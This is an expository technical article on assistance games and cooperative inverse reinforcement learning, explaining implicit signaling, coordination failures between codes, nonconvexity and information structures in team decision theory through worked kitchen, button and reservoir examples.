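# Implicit signaling between a human who knows the goal and an AI that must learn it: why optimal assistance is hard

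## Background: a shared goal that only one party knows

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an assistant who share a goal that only the person knows. The assistant, which may be a robot or software, has to infer the goal at least partly from what the person does. Researchers also call the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from how they behave. Economists and control engineers have studied a more general problem since the 1950s, which is how several people with the same goal but different information should act.

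For example, in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a cook who wants to make either soup or salad and a robot that does not know which. The cook cannot or will not tell it. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Soup also requires puréeing the chopped tomatoes and leaving out spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach. Either party can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the cook cannot finish alone. The pair earns a reward only if they make the intended dish. The robot can infer the cook's goal only from what it sees her chop and when it sees her stand back.

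### The game and its joint policies

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal definition. An assistance game consists of:

- a set of world states *S* (what is on the counter, and in what condition);
- a set of human actions *A*<sub>H</sub> and a set of assistant actions *A*<sub>A</sub>;
- a rule *T* giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
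- a set Θ of possible preferences θ, and a payoff *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>; θ) that both parties receive;
- a prior *P*<sub>0</sub>, the probability distribution over starting states and preferences, which both parties know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less.

A random draw from the prior sets the starting state and θ, and θ stays the same throughout. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state and act, and each then sees what the other did. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) let the human move first within each step, so the assistant can respond to an action at once instead of one step later.

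A joint policy is a pair of rules, one for each party. The human's rule π<sub>H</sub> picks an action from the history so far and θ, while the assistant's rule π<sub>A</sub> uses only the history. The optimal joint policy is the pair with the highest expected sum of discounted payoffs, with the expectation taken over both the possible preferences and chance events in the world. It is therefore a single plan that covers both soup days and salad days. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ.

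The smallest version has one action each. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, write the human's rule as a map from preferences to actions and the assistant's as a map from human actions to responses. The payoff is then

*r*( π<sub>H</sub>(θ), π<sub>A</sub>(π<sub>H</sub>(θ)); θ ).

The human's rule appears twice in that expression, first as an action that affects the payoff directly and then as the only input the assistant gets. Conveying private information through such an action is called implicit signaling, and it causes most of the difficulty in assistance games.

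In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff is the human's payoff by stipulation, so none of the difficulty comes from a clash of interests. Economists who study employers and employees, by contrast, assume that the two want different things, and Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, remarks that incentive theory gets much of its interest from that assumption. If the assistant learned θ, it and the human could act as one decision maker, and the special problem would disappear. The model assumes that engineers can build a system whose payoff really is the human's, which is a separate question.

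### What an action reveals

The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over the human's possible preferences. Bayes' rule says how the belief should change after the human acts: multiply the old probability of each preference by the probability that a human with that preference would have taken the observed action, then rescale so that the results add up to one. In symbols, with *b* for the old belief and *b*′ for the new one,

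*b*′(θ) = π<sub>H</sub>(*a* | θ) *b*(θ) / Σ<sub>θ′</sub> π<sub>H</sub>(*a* | θ′) *b*(θ′).

Suppose the robot is 80 percent sure the cook wants salad and 20 percent sure the cook wants soup, and the cook then does nothing for a turn. Suppose also that a cook who wanted soup would always wait at this point, while a cook who wanted salad would add spinach nine times in ten and wait once in ten. Because the cook waited, the probability of soup rises to 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71 percent, so the robot should now treat soup as the more likely goal.

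If the cook who wants salad also waits every time, perhaps because she expects the robot to get the spinach, the same pause leaves the probability of soup at 20 percent. The cook who wants soup behaves identically in both cases. The difference comes entirely from what she would have done if she had wanted salad, which the robot never observes. This is why Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that changes in belief depend on the human's entire policy, not only on the observed action.

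Fisac and colleagues built their kitchen scenario around such a pause. The robot wrongly believes at first that the cook wants salad, and she waits in the second turn. Her actions are the same however the robot interprets them, but a robot that assumes she ignores its uncertainty never works out that she wants soup. If the robot instead expects her to correct its mistakes, it infers that a cook making salad would have added the spinach by now, and they make the soup.

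In another example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the preference is continuous. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes many more. If the human's rule is to make two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, two staples imply that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. If she instead maximized only the value of her own two items, she would make two staples whenever θ was below 1/2, and the mean would be 1/4, so an observer who doesn't know her rule can't tell which estimate is right.

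The human therefore cannot assume, while she looks for her best action, that the assistant will always draw the same conclusion from a given action. If she adopts a new rule for choosing actions, a well-informed assistant will interpret all her actions differently, including those she has not changed.

### Teams, and two meanings of "optimal"

The general theory of such situations predates the interest in robots. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. He places team theory between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory.

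The standard notation, as in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021), starts from a random state of nature ξ. Member *i* observes *y*<sub>i</sub>, a function of ξ, and uses a rule γ<sub>i</sub> to choose an action *u*<sub>i</sub> = γ<sub>i</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub>). The team wants the list of rules with the lowest expected cost. (Control theorists minimize costs and game theorists maximize payoffs, but the two differ only in sign.) In the kitchen example, ξ is the dish, and the cook observes it. The robot fits less neatly because it observes the cook's action, which is not a function of ξ alone.

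A team whose members have different information can do as well as one whose members are fully informed. *Team Decision Theory*, by Mahajan and Yüksel, gives an example with three states of nature. One member can tell only whether the first state has occurred, the other can tell only whether the third has, and neither affects what the other sees. Checking the losses state by state shows that the best pair of decision rules does as well as two fully informed members could.

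A joint policy is team-optimal if no other joint policy does better. It is person-by-person optimal if no single member can improve it by changing only their own rule. Every team-optimal policy is person-by-person optimal, but the reverse is not always true, as a simplified kitchen example shows. Soup and salad are equally likely. The cook either adds spinach or waits, and the helper then prepares for one of the two dishes. Preparing for the right dish is worth 10 and preparing for the wrong one is worth 0. Adding spinach to a soup subtracts 3 because it has to be fished out.

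| | Cook's rule | Helper's rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | spinach for salad, wait for soup | spinach means salad, waiting means soup | 10 |
| Reversed code | wait for salad, spinach for soup | waiting means salad, spinach means soup | 8.5 |
| No code | always wait | always prepare for salad | 5 |

A code here is a rule by which the human's actions signal preferences, together with the assistant's matching way of interpreting them. All three rows are person-by-person optimal. Under the reversed code, if only the cook changes and stops putting spinach in the soup, the helper still reads a pause as salad, so she gets the wrong help and loses 7. If only the helper switches, he gets every dish wrong. The pair can reach the plain code only if both change together. In the last row, the helper ignores the cook, so she has no reason to signal, and because she doesn't signal,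 the helper has no signal to read.

Fisac and colleagues mention a case in which no code is best. A human presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for red and red for blue works as well as matching the colors, provided both parties use the same code, so they only need to agree on one. In the kitchen example, one code is better than the other, but a pair that improves one rule at a time can stay with the worse code permanently.

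### Convex problems and intractable ones

A minimization problem is convex when its objective, the quantity being minimized, is bowl-shaped and any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Bowl-shaped means that the objective at a weighted average of two solutions is never higher than the same weighted average of their objective values. The bowl has no dips other than its bottom, so a search that keeps moving downhill reaches the best solution from any starting point. When the goal is to maximize a payoff, the bowl is upside down and the search moves uphill. In a nonconvex problem, a weighted average of two good solutions can be worse than both, and a local search can stop at a poor solution.

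The kitchen problem is nonconvex, because mixing its two codes can give a lower payoff than using either one. If each party tosses their own coin to choose between the plain rule and the reversed rule, they misunderstand each other half the time. Their average payoff is then 4.25, which is lower than with either code and even lower than with no code. Even a small amount of mixing hurts. If a pair using the reversed code each independently try the plain one at random one time in ten, their average payoff falls from 8.5 to 6.85. A shared coin that both could see would prevent the misunderstandings, but they would have to arrange it beforehand.

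Mahajan and Yüksel report a result, going back to Radner, that a person-by-person optimal policy is team-optimal if no member's action affects what another observes and the cost is smooth and convex in the actions. The slope of a smooth cost in any joint direction is the sum of the slopes along each member's own direction. Under a person-by-person optimal policy, each of those slopes is zero on average, and a convex cost never falls below its tangent, so no joint change can help. The kitchen example doesn't meet the first condition, because the helper observes the cook's action.

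Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as inputs grow, so it does not rule out quick solutions for particular kinds of instance, or good approximations.

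A nonconvex problem can still be tractable. The small kitchen is nonconvex, but it has only 16 joint policies and anyone can list them. The list grows quickly, though. With *N* preferences, *M*<sub>H</sub> human actions and *M*<sub>A</sub> assistant actions, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count *M*<sub>H</sub><sup>*N*</sup> × *M*<sub>A</sub><sup>*M*<sub>H</sub></sup> joint policies, which comes to 10<sup>20</sup> with ten of each. A long list does not by itself make a problem hard. Route planners find the shortest of an enormous number of routes without trying them all, because the problem has structure they can exploit. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans showed team problems to be NP-hard, which means that no such shortcut exists for team problems in general unless P equals NP.

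### Two lines of research

Team theory began with the economist Jacob Marschak, who proposed in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) that the team, as a particularly simple form of organization, be studied before harder ones. Radner and Marschak worked on the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems* (1955), a discussion paper whose published version came out in 1962. Control engineers took up the subject because some of their systems are also teams. In a power grid, for example, the controller at each generator sees only local measurements but affects the whole network. Work on assistants started in artificial intelligence. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modeled an assistant that sees a person's actions but not the goal, which might be a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. They treated the person's policy as a given part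 of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second decision maker whose policy is also chosen, which gives the human a reason to teach. This change also turned the assistant's problem into a team problem, and their analysis borrows a method from the control literature.

In the older model, assistance can be hard even without signaling. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the assistant's actions is PSPACE-complete even when the human's policy is fixed, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. In their proof, the human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information, so no one is signaling. An assistance game can thus be hard because planning under uncertainty is hard, because the two parties must find a code together, or because a pair that has found a poor code cannot improve it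 by changing one rule at a time. Which of these causes applies in a given game, and what change to the payoff or to who knows what would remove the difficulty?

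## Acting and informing at once

In an assistance game, finding a code is hard because the human's actions do two jobs at once. She signals implicitly when three conditions hold:

- Her action changes the payoff directly, even if the assistant's response stays the same.
- Her rule makes some action more likely under one preference than under another, so the assistant's belief changes when it sees what she did.
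- The assistant's response depends on what she did.

Without the first condition, the action is only a message. Without the second it carries no information, and without the third the information makes no difference. The definition doesn't require the human to intend to communicate. A cook who chops spinach because she wants salad informs the robot without doing anything extra. The problem is hard when the most useful action differs from the most informative one.

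Control theorists use "signaling" in the same way. Ouyang and Teneketzis (2014), in *Signaling for Decentralized Routing in a Queueing Network*, studied two service stations, each with its own queue and controller. A controller can send a waiting customer to the other station, and whether it does so reveals something about the length of its own queue.

Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, distinguish implicit channels from implicit messages. A channel is implicit if the parties communicate through the system they are controlling, and a message is implicit if their actions can change what there is to communicate. In an assistance game, only the channel is implicit, because θ is fixed before anyone acts. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, a two-controller problem from 1968, both the channel and the message are implicit.

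Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, analyze a control problem very close to an assistance game. A leader and a follower must steer a system to a target that only the leader knows. They cannot talk, but both see the system's state. At each step the follower subtracts the movement it can already account for, which leaves the effect of the leader's input plus noise. The leader adds an extra term to its input to convey the target. A stronger term lets the follower learn faster but also pushes the system off course. The extra term would be harder to read if the leader's ordinary steering also depended on the target, so Chen and Gündüz make the leader steer only by what both parties know and put all its private information into the extra term. They prove that the follower's error then shrinks to zero, and in their simulations the total control cost is close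 to what it would be if the leader could announce the target.

### A game with two good codes

The conflict between acting and informing also appears in a much smaller game. The human has one of two equally likely preferences, A or B. She goes left or right, and the assistant sees which way she went and then serves either A or B. The pair scores 1 if the assistant serves her true preference and 0 otherwise, minus 0.4 if she went right.

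| | Human's rule | Assistant's rule | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | always left | always serve A | 0.5 |
| "Right means B" | left for A, right for B | A after left, B after right | 0.8 |
| "Right means A" | right for A, left for B | B after left, A after right | 0.8 |
| Half-and-half blend | left or right by coin toss | A or B by coin toss | 0.3 |

Under either code, the assistant is always correct and the human loses 0.4 half the time, so they average 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In the blend, each of them privately tosses a coin to choose between the two codes. The human still loses 0.4 half the time, but the assistant is correct only half the time.

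### Four related ideas

If she lost nothing by going right, her action would be a message she could send without loss. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the classic model of such messages, in which an informed sender reports to a receiver whose decision affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the true value lies in. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that every game of this kind also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information, so the two can still fail to communicate even when the sender loses nothing by sending a message.

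*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models assistance itself this way. The human's message is a list of her choices between pairs of options, and the paper concludes that an honest list is always best for her. But honesty requires both parties to know what a message means. The meaning is obvious when the human states which of two options she chooses, but "right" means nothing until she and the AI share a code.

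In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), workers know how productive they are and employers don't. Every worker wants the higher wage, so a diploma can distinguish the productive ones only if it is harder for the others to get. In the left/right game, going right loses the same amount of reward under both preferences, but it still works as a signal because a human who wants A has no reason to pass for one who wants B. The loss doesn't make the signal credible, and the human and AI would be better off if they could communicate without it.

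In the early 1960s, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described another double role, which he called dual control. A single controller that doesn't know how a machine responds may push it in an unusual way to find out, even if performance suffers at first. The machine responds to a given push by the same law whatever the controller's plans are, so the controller never has to agree with anyone on what a push means. The assistant in an assistance game can also probe this way, for instance by pausing to see what the human does.

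Legible motion comes from robotics, where the robot is usually the one that knows the goal. In 2013, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa planned robot movements that let an observer work out the goal early. A robot arm might swing wide toward the left-hand cup so that nobody thinks it is reaching for the other one. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) applies the idea to users, who should make their goals legible to an assistant. A robot using legible motion tries to be understood, whereas a human in an assistance game cares about being understood only as far as it raises the payoff. If going right reduced the payoff by 1.2, someone who cared only about being understood would still do it when she wanted B, and the pair would average 0.4 instead of the 0.5 they get from not signaling.

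### Why blending the codes fails

Let *p*(θ) be the probability of each preference. Let π<sub>H</sub>(*a* | θ) be the probability that the human takes action *a* when her preference is θ, and π<sub>A</sub>(*b* | *a*) the probability that the assistant responds to *a* with *b*. The expected payoff is

*V*(π<sub>H</sub>, π<sub>A</sub>) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *p*(θ) π<sub>H</sub>(*a* | θ) π<sub>A</sub>(*b* | *a*) *r*(*a*, *b*; θ).

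With the assistant's rule held fixed, this is a weighted sum of the human's probabilities, so it is linear in her rule. Blending two of her rules therefore blends their payoffs in the same proportions. The same is true of the assistant's rule when hers is fixed, which makes the payoff bilinear. It is not linear when both rules change together, because every term multiplies one of her probabilities by one of the assistant's.

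Now let each party use "right means A" with probability *t* and "right means B" otherwise, tossing separate coins. When their codes match they average 0.8. When the codes differ the assistant is wrong every time, and they average −0.2. Altogether they get

0.8 − 2*t*(1 − *t*),

which is 0.8 at either end and 0.3 in the middle. If the problem were convex, the payoff would never drop below 0.8 along the way.

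*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) describes a joint policy by the probability distribution it produces over outcomes, which here are combinations of preference, action and response. The expected payoff is linear in that distribution, so the nonconvexity must come from the set of distributions that a pair can produce. Averaging the distributions of the two codes gives one in which the human goes right half the time under either preference, yet the assistant always serves the correct one. A human and an assistant who randomize independently can't produce that distribution, because the assistant sees only "left" or "right" and neither action carries any information about the preference.

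According to Yüksel and Saldi, the set is convex if every member knows all that the earlier members knew and did, but in general it is not convex if some member lacks information that an earlier member had. A single controller with a perfect memory satisfies the first condition, so probing of Feldbaum's kind can make planning hard without creating this sort of nonconvexity. The double role of actions causes nonconvexity only when a second party doesn't know what the first one knew.

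They also prove that private coin tosses never help a team, because some pair of deterministic rules always does at least as well. Even with a shared coin, the team would earn only 0.8 in this game, no more than with either code alone.

### Why silence can last

Silence is person-by-person optimal as long as the assistant would respond badly enough to "right". Suppose it serves A after "left" and, after "right", serves B with probability *q*. A human who wants A already gets the full payoff by going left. One who wants B gets 0 by going left and *q* − 0.4 by going right, so she gains from signaling only if *q* is above 0.4. The assistant can't improve the outcome alone either. It only ever sees "left" and learns nothing from it, so it is correct half the time whatever it serves. Changing *q* has no effect while she never goes right.

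The whole game fits into one line. Let *x* be the probability that she goes right when she wants B, and *w* the probability that she goes right when she wants A. Let *s* be the probability that the assistant serves A after "left" plus the probability that it serves B after "right". Then

*V* = 0.5 + 0.5*x*(*s* − 1.4) + 0.5*w*(0.6 − *s*).

*s* is 2 under "right means B" and 0 under "right means A". If *s* is above 1.4, she should go right when she wants B, and if it is below 0.6, she should go right when she wants A. Between those values, she should always go left. The assistant should raise *s* if *x* is larger than *w* and lower it if *x* is smaller. If *x* and *w* are equal, it has no reason to do either.

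A silent pair with *s* = 1.2 is therefore at a local maximum. No small change raises the payoff above 0.5, even if both parties make one at the same time. If the assistant always serves A, so that *s* = 1, and the human alone switches to "right means B", the pair's average payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.3 until the assistant learns the new signal.

The assistant could change first. As long as the human never goes right, it can adopt the rule of serving B after "right" without losing anything, and the human would then gain by signaling. But she would have to know about the new rule, and she can't discover it by watching the assistant, because the assistant would only act on it after she goes right.

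### Acting as if the assistant weren't there

In the left/right game, a human who ignores the assistant always goes left. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that ignoring the assistant can be a mistake even when the assistant has adapted perfectly to being ignored. Their proof uses the office-supplies example, in which each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

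A human who considers only her own items switches from two staples to two paperclips at θ = 0.5, and makes one of each only at exactly that value. The assistant's best response to that rule gives her three possible outcomes:

| Human makes | Assistant then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

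The middle row is best whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 and raises the value of the assistant's items by 4.1. So once the assistant has adapted to a human who ignores it, she does better by taking it into account. The assistant's responses remain the best ones after she changes her rule, so the new pair of rules is stable.

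The average gain here is small because θ is seldom close enough to 0.5 for the change to matter. By the table's figures, the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem shows that the incentive exists, but its size depends on the game.

It was much larger in a simulation by the same researchers. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. A human who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. One who planned the demonstration as a lesson visited both good areas. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the lesson cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when preferences depended on three features of the map, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when they depended on ten. Regret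 is the payoff lost compared with a robot that knew the preference from the start. The simulated teacher knew how the robot drew its inferences, which a real person may not, so experiments on human teaching are needed to find out how people behave.

### Why a shared payoff is not enough

Two parties who want exactly the same thing have no reason to mislead each other, and once they have a good signaling code, neither wants to abandon it. A natural objection, then, is that they should coordinate automatically.

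All of that is true in the left/right game, but the human and the AI still can't work out from it which code to use. Swapping A and B everywhere leaves the game unchanged, so any argument for "right means B" is an equally good argument for "right means A". Two parties who reason perfectly but separately can therefore settle on different codes, and they then average −0.2, which is worse than silence.

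A human who is careful about how the assistant might interpret her actions may again choose not to signal. Suppose she wants B and thinks the assistant uses the code "right means B" with probability *c* and the opposite code otherwise. Going right gives her *c* − 0.4 on average and going left gives her 1 − *c*, so she should signal only if *c* is above 0.7. If she has no idea which code the assistant uses, she expects 0.1 from going right and 0.5 from going left. She goes left, as she would if she wanted A, so the assistant learns nothing even though neither of them has made a mistake.

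The human and robot can fail to coordinate even when signaling wouldn't make the human's demonstration any worse. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game in which a robot watches a demonstration in a place without lava and later has to choose whether to enter one that has it. Some humans like lava and others dislike it, but they agree on everything else. Each human has several equally good demonstrations to choose from, so she could use her choice to show the robot whether she likes lava. But if she chooses at random, the robot can't learn about lava from her choice and may as well ignore it. If the robot is going to ignore it, she has no reason to stop choosing at random. These strategies are best responses to each other, even though the pair could do better.

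The parties have a reason to prefer one code when the game is less symmetric. If only one human in five wants B, "right means B" yields 0.92 because she seldom has to give up reward to signal, while "right means A" yields 0.68. Both parties can work out the same code separately, provided each expects the other to do so. Silence now yields 0.8, and it is still person-by-person optimal, because a human who wants B gains from going right only if the assistant would respond with B more than 40 percent of the time.

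## Which information structures make a team problem easy

In the left/right game, the assistant sees the human's action but not the preference behind it. Whether a team has this kind of gap depends on its information structure, which specifies what each member knows when acting and whose actions affect whose information. If everyone who must interpret an action knows the information it was based on, and the cost function is convex, a pair that improves one member's decision rule at a time can't get stuck at a poor joint policy. An assistance game has one such gap, because the assistant must interpret the human's action without knowing her preference.

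### Four structures

Suppose Ana and Ben each control a gate that releases water from a reservoir. Each reads a gauge, and both want to keep the level right without releasing much water.

| Structure | Definition | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No one's action affects what anyone else observes | They read their gauges at dawn and open their gates at the same moment |
| Classical | Everyone knows all that earlier members knew | Ana acts in the morning. Ben acts in the afternoon and has her reading as well as his own |
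| Partially nested | Anyone whose information depends on another's action knows what that other knew | They act every hour on two linked reservoirs. Water takes an hour to flow from one to the other, and so do their messages, which report every reading |
| Nonclassical | Someone's information depends on another's action, but they don't know what that other knew | Ana acts in the morning. Ben sees the new level in the afternoon and never learns her reading |

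Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, drew teams as diagrams. A solid line runs from Ana to Ben if her action changes what he observes, and a dotted line joins them if he also has the information she had. In a partially nested structure, which many authors call quasi-classical, every solid line is accompanied by a dotted line. A static team has no solid lines, so it is partially nested.

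If Ana and Ben act only once each, a partially nested structure must be either static or classical. The hourly example is neither, but it is still partially nested. At ten o'clock neither knows the other's ten o'clock reading, but by the time the water Ben released at ten reaches Ana's gauge, she has his report.

### Radner's theorem for static teams

Radner proved in 1962 that a static team has exactly one person-by-person optimal joint policy if its cost is quadratic and strictly convex and its information is jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the uncertain quantities follows a bell curve. That policy is therefore team-optimal, and it is also linear, which means each member multiplies their observations by fixed weights and adds a constant.

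In the static example, let the reservoir hold a surplus *x* with mean 0 and variance 1, where a negative surplus is a shortage. Ana reads *y*<sub>A</sub> = *x* + *v*<sub>A</sub> and Ben reads *y*<sub>B</sub> = *x* + *v*<sub>B</sub>. The two gauge errors are independent of each other and of the surplus, with mean 0 and variance 1, and everything is Gaussian. Ana releases *u*<sub>A</sub>, Ben releases *u*<sub>B</sub>, and their expected cost is

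E[(*x* − *u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>)² + *u*<sub>A</sub>² + *u*<sub>B</sub>²].

With Ben's rule fixed, Ana does best where the slope of the expected cost in her own action is zero, given her reading:

2*u*<sub>A</sub> + E[*u*<sub>B</sub> | *y*<sub>A</sub>] = E[*x* | *y*<sub>A</sub>].

Half the variance in her reading is gauge error, so she expects a surplus of *y*<sub>A</sub>/2 and expects Ben's gauge to show *y*<sub>A</sub>/2 as well. If he releases a fraction *b* of his reading, her best release is (1 − *b*)/4 of hers. Ben reasons the same way about her, and each fraction is the best response to the other only if both are 1/5. The expected cost is then 0.6, compared with 1 if neither releases anything and 0.56 if they pool their readings.

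The general proof follows the same steps. Gaussian estimates are linear in the observations, so when everyone uses a linear rule, their optimality conditions become a set of linear equations for the weights, with exactly one solution. Strict convexity then rules out any other person-by-person optimal policy, including a nonlinear one.

*Multi-Objective Linear Quadratic Team Optimization* (2012) gives a more geometric proof, in which the best linear policy is the closest point, among all those the members can reach, to what a fully informed team would do. In the example, the error remaining in Ana's condition is 2*u*<sub>A</sub> + *u*<sub>B</sub> − *x*, which is uncorrelated with her reading. Because the error and her reading are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent, so no function of her reading, linear or nonlinear, can help her predict the error.

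Without the Gaussian assumption, the best rules may be nonlinear, but Radner's more general result for smooth convex costs still holds. Krainak and colleagues later relaxed one of that result's technical conditions, according to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018).

Radner's theorem also requires convexity. Suppose two people in separate rooms each choose the left or the right door. They get 10 if both go left, 8 if both go right and 0 otherwise. This team is static, and both going right is person-by-person optimal, because either of them would lose 8 by switching alone. The theorem doesn't apply because there is no action halfway between the doors, and letting them choose at random doesn't help because the payoff is then bilinear, as in the left/right game. So a static structure is not enough by itself, which fits with the result, recounted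 in *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, that static team problems are NP-hard in general.

### Subtracting the effect of earlier actions

Ho and Chu extended Radner's result to teams in which actions affect what others see. They studied linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, in which observations depend linearly on earlier actions and on Gaussian uncertainties, and the cost is quadratic and strictly convex. They proved that a partially nested team with such a problem also has a unique optimal policy, and that this policy is linear. The proof converts the team into a static one.

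Let Ana act in the morning, as in the classical example. Ben's gauge then shows the surplus that remains after her release,

*m* = *x* − *u*<sub>A</sub> + *v*<sub>B</sub>,

and he also has her reading *y*<sub>A</sub>. The conversion has four steps:

1. Ben knows Ana's rule, because they agreed on a joint policy beforehand. He applies it to her reading and works out exactly how much she released.
2. He removes the effect of her release from his own observation. This gives *m* + *u*<sub>A</sub> = *x* + *v*<sub>B</sub>, which is what his gauge would have shown if she had done nothing.
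3. He now has *x* + *v*<sub>A</sub> and *x* + *v*<sub>B</sub>, and neither depends on Ana's rule. He can also recover *m* from them, so he has neither gained nor lost information. The team is static, and Radner's theorem applies.
4. After solving the static problem, he rewrites his rule in terms of what he actually sees.

With the same cost function as before, Ana should release *y*<sub>A</sub>/6. Ben's rule in the static problem is *y*<sub>A</sub>/12 + (*x* + *v*<sub>B</sub>)/6. To account for her release, he replaces *x* + *v*<sub>B</sub> with *m* + *y*<sub>A</sub>/6, which gives *y*<sub>A</sub>/9 + *m*/6.

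Ana can't use her release to tell Ben anything here, because he already has her reading. If he didn't have it, her rule would affect how well he could estimate the remaining surplus. She could, for example, exaggerate large surpluses so that they stood out from the error in his gauge. *Stochastic Nestedness and the Belief Sharing Information Pattern* (Yüksel, 2009) points out that the cost is then generally no longer quadratic in the first person's action and may not be convex.

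The subtraction does not depend on the cost, and Ho and Chu note that it can work without linear observations or Gaussian uncertainty if Ben can still undo the effect of Ana's action. Her rule must be deterministic, because if she decides by tossing a private coin, Ben can know everything she knew before the toss and still not know what she did. This requirement does not hurt the team, since private randomization never helps it.

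Another conversion, due to Hans Witsenhausen, makes many nonclassical teams static too. It treats each observation as pure noise and moves the observation's dependence on earlier actions into the cost, by weighting each outcome by how likely the observation would have been given those actions. Zhu and Başar (2026) use this conversion in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* to show that an optimal policy exists. The weighting can make a convex cost nonconvex, whereas the subtraction in a partially nested team leaves the cost function unchanged, a difference that *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) emphasizes. Yüksel and Saldi prove that a team problem is convex exactly when its static version is, so making a team static helps only if the new cost is convex.

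### The broken link in an assistance game

In an assistance game, both parties act repeatedly, so there are four links to check.

| Whose action | Whose later information it affects | Does the later party know what the earlier one knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Human's | Human's | Yes, if she remembers it |
| Assistant's | Assistant's | Yes, if it keeps a record |
| Assistant's | Human's | Yes, if she sees everything it sees |
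| Human's | Assistant's | No, because it doesn't know θ |

The last link makes the game nonclassical. The assistant can't work out what action the human's rule prescribes, because the rule depends on θ. If it knew θ, as it would in a partially nested team, it would learn nothing new from seeing her action. In the one-round game, it doesn't know θ and can learn about it only from that action.

In the standard model, the link from the assistant to the human holds because both see the same history and the human also knows θ. It often fails with real assistants, which may have information the human lacks. A kitchen robot's camera might show mold on the tomatoes that the cook hasn't seen, or a software assistant might have read files that its user hasn't opened. If the robot then throws the tomatoes away, the cook has to work out why, so the two need codes for signaling in both directions.

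An information structure that isn't partially nested causes difficulty partly because the team members share a goal. Ho and Chu also considered a zero-sum game in which neither player sees the other's measurements. That structure isn't partially nested either, yet linear rules are optimal for both players. Ho and Chu attribute this mainly to the absence of cooperation, since opponents have no reason to help each other learn.

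### Giving the assistant what the human knows

The most direct way to make a team problem easier is to give the later party everything the earlier one knew. Zhu and Başar calculate how much this helps in a version of Witsenhausen's counterexample with several controllers. The first controller sees the starting state exactly and is penalized for changing it. The last can cancel whatever remains without penalty, but it sees the state only through noise. If every controller also receives its predecessors' observations, the cost under Witsenhausen's original payoff falls to zero, because the last controller can cancel the state exactly while the others do nothing.

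Ho and Chu's theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for linear rules to be optimal. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) shows that linear rules are still optimal in the original two-controller problem, which doesn't meet that condition, if the penalty for changing the state is large enough.

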